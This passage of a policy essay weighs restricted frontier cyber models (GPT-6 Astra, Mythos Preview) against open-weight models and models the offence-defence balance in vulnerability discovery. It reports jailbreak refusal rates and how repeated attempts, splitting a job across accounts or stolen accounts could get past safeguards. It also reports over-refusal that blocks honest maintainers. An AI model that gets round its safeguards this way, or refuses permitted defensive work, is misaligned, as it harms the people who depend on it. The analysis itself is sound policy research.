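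With Blue, both models also completed every task that involved finding, analysing and patching vulnerabilities. OpenAI reserves the advanced requests for Red. With Red, GPT-5.6 Cyber completes nearly all of them.

### The cost to honest users

The first row of the table matters most to maintainers. They rely on working demonstrations to rule out false alarms, and Astra almost never provides one to an ordinary user. The maintainer of the image library may ask for a damaged picture to confirm a reported flaw, but an attacker may make the same request in the same words.

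Suppose 1,000 ordinary users ask Astra for a proof of concept and ten of them are criminals. If Astra completes 2.4% of requests regardless of who asks, it refuses about 966 honest users and nearly all of the ten criminals. Checking who the users are could avoid most of these 966 refusals, but only for users who apply and qualify.

Axios reports that many defenders have run into high refusal rates across the leading models, including OpenAI's. OpenAI admits that Astra's safeguards cause more friction than it ultimately intends and may interrupt long-running tasks and work unrelated to security. In ChatGPT and Codex, a user may be able to review a paused task and let it continue, but a task run through OpenAI's API stops.

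### What the refusal rates show

In OpenAI's own tests, Astra refused 91.5% of harmful cyber requests disguised to get past its training, and Sol refused 59%. Nobody outside the company has confirmed these figures. The comparison is somewhat unfair to Sol, because OpenAI's attacking models designed such prompts to defeat earlier GPT models. To check that Astra hadn't just learned to resist one attacker's style, OpenAI took half the prompts in its fixed test set from an attacker it hadn't used in training.

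Even with a 91.5% refusal rate, a patient attacker may eventually succeed. If each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of success, ten attempts would have about a 59% chance of at least one success. Real attempts aren't independent, and they would also have to get past the classifiers that screen the public version. OpenAI may restrict or ban an account after repeated attempts. But an attacker can split a job into harmless-looking pieces across several accounts, or steal a trusted defender's account. OpenAI lists all of these tactics among the threats it plans for.

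Four outside security firms tested Astra with its safeguards on and found no jailbreak serious enough to meet OpenAI's criteria. In its own searches, OpenAI found new jailbreaks that produced help with exploits, and it then added protections against them. Newer models aren't always harder to jailbreak. thezvi notes that in November OpenAI had to adjust what the GPT-6.2 models refuse after their resistance to jailbreaks got worse.

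OpenAI pointed to these safeguards when it replied to the Zero Energy results. It said that AISI had tested a pre-launch version and that the public version has stricter protections, according to TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte*.

### Measuring how far open models lag behind

Restricting access to the best closed models does little to hinder attackers once an open-weight model can do the same things. To estimate how long that takes, AISI tests an open model, finds the earlier closed model with a similar score and counts the months between their release dates.

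GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model released in June 2026, did about as well on AISI's narrow tasks as Claude Opus 4.6, released in February. This four-month lag was similar at all four levels of difficulty. On The Last Ones, GLM-5.2 only got as far as Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, a lag of almost seven months. In 2025, AISI had measured lags of six to ten months.

AISI treats the seven-month figure as weaker evidence because it comes from only a few ranges. It also can't tell whether GLM-5.2 got stuck because it lacked cyber skill or because it couldn't keep a long plan going. AISI didn't tune its set-up for the open models, so it may have slightly underestimated them.

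The method measures the lag on the day an open model comes out, when the lag is shortest. DeepSeek V4-Pro came out in April, five months after Opus 4.5, and matched it on the narrow tasks. If no better open model came out before GLM-5.2, the lag grew to seven months by June, then fell to four when GLM-5.2 was released.

A lag in months is also a poor measure of the gap in ability. In July Kimi K3 got about as far on The Last Ones as Opus 4.6, which had come out five months earlier, so the usual method puts Kimi K3 five months behind. Yet the best American models got more than 11 steps further in the same assessment, because closed models had improved so much since February. The lag measures how long ago closed models had the ability that open models have now. It can predict when open models will catch up only if they can make the same jump in about the same time, and AISI warns that its results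 don't show whether they will.

### Whether restriction buys time

Peter Haigh of the NCSC estimates that open models lag by four to six months and expects them to match Astra's cyber abilities during 2027, according to Help Net Security. Astra was released in September 2026, so that lag would mean a match between January and March 2027. The ten-month lag of 2025 would mean a match in July, so his forecast allows for open models to progress more slowly than they have recently.

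If the same lag of four to seven months holds for Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, an open model should have matched it between August and November. Figueiredo (2026) reports that in June Andrew Strait, a senior AISI official, gave a similar estimate of five to seven months. Kimi K3 fell well short of Mythos Preview in July, but that was before the forecast period began. Running the open models of late 2026 on the tasks that Mythos Preview solved would test the forecast better than another comparison with Opus 4.6.

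So restricting access probably delays attackers by months, at least for the hardest attacks. How much this helps defenders depends on when they get the restricted model. OpenAI gave Astra's advanced cyber abilities to a small group of testers first and planned to give Daybreak Blue members access later. If open models catch up after six months and a company waits two months for access, it has four months left. That may be enough for a company that patches within 60 to 90 days, but not for a hospital that takes 491 days.

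Some defenders have used the time to look for flaws in their own systems. Paul Chichester, the NCSC's director of operations, says frontier models have found flaws in British government systems that would once have taken weeks or months to find (Witts, 2026, *Frontier AI Models Are An Opportunity For Security Teams To “Get Ahead”*).

Restricting access to the best models does much less to prevent attacks that don't need them. The criminals and spies using ARTEX mostly chose cheap DeepSeek models, and the NCSC predicted in 2025 that most threat groups would rely on commercial and open-source models. AISI estimates that, at list prices, a 100-million-token attempt at The Last Ones costs about $85 with Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. The DeepSeek model doesn't get as far, but an attacker could make about 70 attempts with it for the price of one with Opus.

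### The case for and against open models

The main argument against releasing a highly capable open model is that nobody can take it back. If criminals misuse Astra, OpenAI can close their accounts, improve its classifiers or withdraw the model. The developer of an open model has no such control over copies that people have already downloaded. Refusal training doesn't help much. DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused AISI's tasks, but AISI got past this by asking again. Kimi K3 helped with exploits and attacks without refusing.

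Mathur reports that, according to AISI, an attacker trying to repeat Astra's test results against a real target would have to get past the model's safeguards and monitoring, find a way into the network, and avoid or outpace its defenders. An attacker with an equally capable open-weight model would not face the safeguards and monitoring, but would still have to do the rest.

Defenders also have good reasons to want open models. A hospital can run one on its own machines without sending patient records or details of unpatched flaws to an outside company. It can also adapt the model to its own systems, and it doesn't need anyone's approval. OpenAI offers defenders $1 billion in credits, which reduce what they pay for Daybreak but don't make them eligible to use it. OpenAI also limits access in countries it considers high-risk.

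Approved users can also suddenly lose access to a closed model. According to a University of Surrey press release, export controls led one company to switch off its restricted models for everyone because it couldn't separate foreign users from domestic ones quickly enough. Without warning, users in allied countries lost access until the controls ended on 1 July.

A hospital with an open model would have kept working, though with a less capable tool. Rogoyski and Woodward argue in the Surrey paper that open models can replace the best closed ones only up to a point. Open models can also run into legal limits. The United States has reportedly considered restricting domestic access to Chinese open models. Copies already downloaded would still run, but an American hospital might no longer be allowed to use them.

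## Whether attackers or defenders gain more

AI can help both attackers and defenders but help one side more. Researchers call the relative advantage of the two sides the offence-defence balance. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), AI built for defence can shift this balance unpredictably, partly because criminals can also use a tool that helps maintainers find flaws. Most of the disagreement over which side gains more is about how many flaws defenders can remove, and how soon.

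### The case for defenders

Mozilla's *The zero-days are numbered* makes the most confident case that defenders gain more. Browser makers could never find every flaw, so they settled for making attacks very expensive. An attacker could still spend months of expert labour looking for one flaw that automatic tools had missed. If a model can find whatever an expert can, defenders can afford to find those flaws too. Mozilla hasn't yet seen a kind of flaw that people can find and Claude Mythos Preview can't. Mozilla argues that Firefox's defects are finite and that defenders can now find them all.

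Defenders usually have the source code, which attackers often lack for closed software. Much important software is open source, so attackers can read it too, but its maintainers still know better than an outsider what the code is supposed to do. An organisation can also give an agent access that an outsider would have to steal, as AISI did when it let models examine a copy of its cloud platform from an ordinary user's account.

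Defenders may also get the strongest models first. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (Mosk, 2026) compared 13 American organisations in Project Glasswing with 267 Chinese firms that Anthropic's terms barred from using its models. Relative to the Chinese firms, the Glasswing firms more than doubled the number of flaws they disclosed, and disclosed about two and a half times as many high-impact ones. The average Glasswing firm went from publishing about four flaws a month that its own staff had found to publishing 32 a month with access to Anthropic's model.

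A head start helps only those who get it, and only until attackers have similar models. But Mosk found that some of the benefit may have spread. Outside researchers who had worked only on the Glasswing firms' code reported 57% fewer flaws there after the launch, and about two and a half times as many in other companies' code. Part of the 57% fall may be the continuation of an earlier decline.

Defenders can also test code before releasing it. Google's Big Sleep found its first SQLite flaw before the flaw reached an official release, so users didn't need a patch. Testing before release doesn't protect old code already in use, but the benefit grows as new versions replace that code.

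Finally, a fix permanently removes a flaw from every machine that installs it. That matters less if a program has an almost endless supply of flaws. In *Will AI Make Cyber Swords or Shields* (2022), Lohn and Jackson model the discovery of flaws as slowing over time, though it may continue for years. In their model, a simple fuzzer runs out of new flaws after a few months, but people in a bug bounty programme, who are paid for each flaw they report, still find some after ten years, as does an AI system that works ten times as fast as they do. But the later flaws are also harder for attackers to find, so removing the easy ones still makes an attack take more work.

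Maschmeyer (2026), in *The AI Revolution in Cyber Conflict*, argues that AI will also help defenders more once an attack is under way. Intruders have to deceive people and systems, while defenders have to detect the intruders. He thinks language models are good at recognising patterns but bad at creative deception, and that they make attackers more efficient without making the best attackers more effective. For example, hacktivists who used Claude and ChatGPT against the Mexican government took 150 gigabytes of data. A month earlier, a group of human hackers had taken more than 15 times as much.

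Later results support only part of this argument. GPT-6 Astra was barely better than its predecessor at evasion, as Maschmeyer would expect. But OpenAI's agents have since used exploit techniques that the company's experts had never seen, which weakens his claim that models struggle to produce original attacks. In tests on attacked machines, models also often missed the mechanisms that would let the intruder back in, so they are less reliable at detection than he suggests.

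### The case for attackers

The classic argument for attackers, as the US National Academies state it, is that defenders must protect everything all the time, while attackers need to succeed only once. Andrew Lohn's *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) lists some advantages for defenders, who design the network and can watch it. An attacker also has to get through all of the network's defences, so a single flaw may give an intruder a laptop but not the customer database. But a large network offers many routes, and on AISI's Zero Energy range the Astra models found one that nobody had planted. Nobody was monitoring that network, so the argument for attackers is strongest where monitoring is poor.

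*Tipping the Scales* (2025), from the American think tank CNAS, argues that computing costs could increase attackers' advantage. A defender may not be able to afford to run the best model on all its systems, while an attacker can run it on one promising target.

This argument is weaker for widely used software. OpenAI's search of the Linux kernel was expensive, but such a search can protect every Linux user. The argument is stronger for a company's own code and settings, which no other defender is likely to search. Even there, skilled people may be scarcer than computing power, as AISI's search of its own cloud platform suggests.

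Attackers also benefit when fixes arrive late. Mosk offers some evidence that this isn't happening. The Glasswing firms took no longer than before to fix flaws reported by outsiders, even while disclosing far more flaws, and he detected no change in the number of flaws that attackers exploited. But he could measure only flaws that firms had fixed and disclosed, and he couldn't see when users installed the fixes.

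Mosk also found that attackers exploited a smaller share of the Glasswing firms' disclosed flaws, but that share can fall just because firms disclose more. If attackers exploit six of 400 disclosed flaws, the share is 1.5%. If firms then disclose another 400 that attackers never use, the share halves, but attackers still exploit six. Mosk's data rule out a doubling in the number of exploited flaws but not a moderate change. He found no evidence that attackers used the extra disclosures, and no fall yet in the number of zero-days they exploited. Such a fall could take longer to appear, because attackers had probably developed most of their 2026 zero-days before the project began.

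Old systems may never get a fix. Murphy and Stone (2025), in *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders*, describe the 2017 breach of Equifax, a credit reporting agency. Equifax patched most of its systems within days of a public warning about a flaw, but missed one old application. Attackers got in through that application two months later and stole records on about 148 million Americans. Equifax noticed the intrusion 76 days after it began.

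Most badly protected organisations have avoided a disastrous cyber attack. Murphy and Stone think this is largely because skilled attackers were scarce and had better targets. Suppose an attack has a 10% chance of earning $5,000, or $500 on average. An attacker who has to spend $2,000 on an expert's time would expect to lose money, but one who could use an AI agent for $200 would expect to profit. Cheaper attacks could therefore put an organisation at risk even if its defences haven't got worse.

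Attackers' last advantage is that they lose little when an attack fails. CNAS points out that defenders lose more when their AI makes a mistake, such as shutting down a working server. But a failed attack can alert the target or lead the police to the attacker. Murphy and Stone expect AI agents to leave fewer clues, because the agents work around the clock and can write new tools instead of reusing old ones. Attackers can still expose themselves in other ways, as the ARTEX operators did when they left their databases open.

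### A simple model

Murphy and Stone summarise a 2019 argument by Garfinkel and Dafoe that growing investment by both sides helps attackers at first and defenders later. While investment is low, defenders have probably missed any flaw an attacker finds. Once it is high, defenders can find nearly all the flaws in a fixed system, because the number of flaws is finite.

A small model with invented numbers shows how this works. A program has 100 flaws. Attackers find a share a of them, and defenders independently find and fix a share d. The number left for attackers alone is:

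100 × a × (1 − d)

| Attackers find | Defenders find and fix | Left for attackers |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 50% | 5 |
| 50% | 80% | 10 |
| 50% | 95% | 2.5 |

Between the first two rows, both sides improve and defenders still find more flaws than attackers do, but the number of usable flaws attackers end up with doubles. This is because the share attackers find grows fivefold, while the share defenders miss falls only from 50% to 20%. Defenders would have to fix 90% of the flaws to keep the number of usable flaws at five. Even raising the share they fix from 80% to 95% would cut the missed flaws by three quarters.

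Suppose attackers and defenders independently search for the same 100 flaws, and attackers can use only those that defenders miss. If both sides always find the same share, attackers have on average nine usable flaws when that share is 10%, 25 when it is 50%, and nine again when it is 90%. The same technology can therefore help attackers at first and defenders later.

### When both sides find the same flaws

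The model assumes that attackers and defenders find flaws independently of each other, which is unlikely if both use similar AI models. Suppose that, out of 100 flaws, attackers find 50 and defenders fix 80. Attackers would have none left to exploit if defenders fixed every flaw the attackers found, and 20 if the attackers found every flaw the defenders missed. The table's figure of ten is halfway between these extremes.

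Different people seem to find the same flaws more often than they used to. *The Benefits of Vulnerability Discovery and Bug Bounty Programs* (2023) cites earlier estimates that 1% to 9% of vulnerabilities are rediscovered, and a later study that put the rate higher. In *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age*, Bagnall (2026) says that "maybe a third" of valid security bugs in Samba, a file-sharing program he works on, are reported more than once. Linus Torvalds, who leads Linux development, complains of "enormous duplication" by people using the same tools, according to Linux Pro Magazine's *AI Flooding the Linux Kernel Security Mailing List*. These accounts cover people who report the flaws they find, which attackers don't do, so the overlap between attackers' and defenders' discoveries could be higher or lower.

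Different models may overlap much less in the flaws they find. In *Benchmarking Mythos-Linked Bug Rediscovery*, David and Gervais (2026) gave three models the files containing six flaws linked to Mythos Preview. Each model had three attempts at each flaw, and only six of the 54 attempts found the target flaw. GPT-5.5 succeeded five times, a model labelled Claude Opus 4.7 once and Kimi K2 never. Four of the six successes were on the same flaw, a fairly obvious one in the FreeBSD operating system.

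This test probably understates how much the best models overlap. The models could read the code but had small budgets, and the technical name given for Opus 4.7 belongs to a much older Claude model, which may be the one that was tested. The result still suggests that models tend to find the same easy flaws but different hard ones. An attacker whose model is better than the defender's, or just different, could therefore find some flaws that the defender misses.

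Overlap between the flaws that attackers and defenders find helps defenders only after they fix those flaws. Until then, it makes delay more dangerous. Suppose maintainers are fixing 100 confirmed flaws. If attackers have a 5% chance of finding each one before its fix is ready, they will find about five, compared with about 33 if the chance is one in three.

For this reason Bachmeyer (2026), writing in the same mailing-list discussion as Bagnall, wants maintainers to treat any flaw found with a public model as already public and to fix it quickly in the open. Linux now generally does this for flaws found with AI, according to Security Boulevard's *Torvalds Offers Guidance as AI Bug Reports Clog Up Linux Security Workflow* (2026). Bagnall points out the drawback that models also make it easier to turn a patch or an announcement into an exploit, so it matters more that everyone can patch at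 the same time.

### New code and code written by AI

Real programs also gain flaws as developers add code. If the program starts a year with 100 flaws, defenders fix half of them, and new code adds 50, it will start the next year with 100 again. In general, the number of flaws settles at the number added each year divided by d, the share fixed each year. The table shows this number for other cases.

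| Attackers find | Defenders find and fix | New flaws a year | Flaws at the start of each year | Left for attackers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 50% | 50 | 100 | 5 |
| 50% | 80% | 50 | about 63 | about 6 |
| 50% | 80% | 100 | 125 | 12.5 |
| 50% | 95% | 100 | about 105 | about 2.6 |

In the third row, defenders are much better at finding flaws than in the first row, but the program still has more of them because developers add them twice as fast. AI could cause such an increase. The October 2025 update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) warns that coding assistants can introduce vulnerabilities into widely used applications.

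The number of new flaws in released software depends on how much code developers write, how many flaws each line contains and what share of those flaws reviewers catch before release. If AI triples the amount of code and reviewers catch the same share, the number of flaws per line must fall by two thirds to keep the total from rising.

Schneier (2026), in *How Dangerous Is Anthropic's Mythos AI?*, expects models to get better at writing secure software, which is a main reason he thinks defenders will have the advantage in the long run. But Mozilla raises the possibility in a footnote that if AI makes programs too complex for people to understand, flaws could become harder to find at least as fast as models get better at finding them. Having a model check its own code may not be enough, because it could miss the same mistake when writing the code and again when checking it.

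### The transition and the long run

Many people who expect defenders to win also expect a difficult period first. Schneier and Raghavan (2026) write in *What Anthropic’s Mythos Means for the Future of Cybersecurity* that AI will favour defence "eventually, probably", especially for phones, browsers and major internet services, which are easy to patch. They warn that there may first be "a few years of constant hacks", because nobody can update all the connected cars, electrical transformers and old banking systems fast enough.

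The transition is dangerous because AI speeds up finding and exploiting flaws more than installing fixes. *Dynamic Attack Surfaces* (2026) models each unpatched flaw as attracting attackers, with new ones arriving faster the more it already has. The expected number of exploits stays finite only if attackers' activity grows more slowly than both discovery and patching. In this model, a modest delay in patching could therefore cause disproportionate harm.

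The same improvement in AI can make a well-funded software firm safer and a hospital with old equipment less safe. Suppose both run the program with 100 flaws, and no new code is added. The firm installs every fix immediately, while the hospital installs only 40% of them.

| | Before: attackers find 10%, maker fixes 50% | After: attackers find 50%, maker fixes 95% |
|---|---|---|
| Software firm, installs every fix | 5 | 2.5 |
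| Hospital, installs 40% of fixes | 8 | 31 |

The firm's exposure halves, while the hospital's almost quadruples. After the improvement, the program's maker has fixed 95 flaws, but the hospital has installed only 38 of the fixes. Its copy still has 62 flaws, and attackers find half of them. The hospital's real exposure could be higher, because attackers can study the patches to learn what flaws they fix. If they learned about every fixed flaw that way, they could use about 60 flaws against the hospital.

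These are counts of usable flaws, and a flaw doesn't always lead to a successful attack, especially if the hospital restricts access to its old equipment. Peter Haigh of the NCSC also advises organisations to make sure they can isolate and recover compromised systems while keeping critical services running, according to Infosecurity Magazine. For a hospital that can't install most fixes, that ability may be more useful than a better tool for finding flaws.

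Even Maschmeyer expects small organisations with few resources to suffer more attacks. In 2025 the NCSC predicted a "digital divide" between systems that keep up with AI-enabled threats and a large proportion that don't. It saw only a remote chance that everyone would have access to AI for cyber defence by 2027.

Long-run security gains may also reach some systems later than others. Mozilla can send most Firefox users a fix within days. But if a hospital buys a scanner in 2026 and uses it for 15 years without updates, the scanner will still have its original flaws in 2041, however secure new software has become.

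### Measurements that would help decide

Researchers could measure overlap by having two teams search the same program separately with different models. Suppose one team finds 60 flaws, the other finds 50, and 30 are on both lists. The second team found half of the flaws the first team found, so it has probably found about half of all the flaws, which suggests a total of about 100. If only 10 were on both lists, the estimate would be 300. The estimate will be too low if the models tend to miss the same flaws, so the teams should also use different methods.

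How often defenders and attackers find the same flaws matters more but is harder to measure. When investigators catch someone using a zero-day, they could check whether a defender had already found it and was waiting for a fix. Anthropic's published fingerprints could help prove that the company knew about a flaw before the attack. If many zero-days were already known to defenders and awaiting fixes, fixing flaws faster would prevent more attacks than searching for more of them.

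If defenders are getting ahead, the number of zero-days that attackers use should eventually fall. Mosk counts only about four a month across all the Glasswing firms, so even a large drop would be hard to detect in six months of data. Researchers should also record when each newly found flaw entered the code. If models find mostly old flaws and each search finds fewer, the number left is probably shrinking. If they keep finding recent ones, developers are replacing the flaws that defenders remove. Comparing AI-written and human-written code of the same kind, after the same review, would show whether the AI-written code has more flaws.

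To test Maschmeyer's argument, evaluators need to run strong attacking agents against monitored networks and record how often and how quickly defenders catch them, and how much legitimate work the defenders interrupt. Some of the networks should resemble a hospital's, with machines that nobody can patch, because a result from a software firm's network would be weak evidence about such networks.
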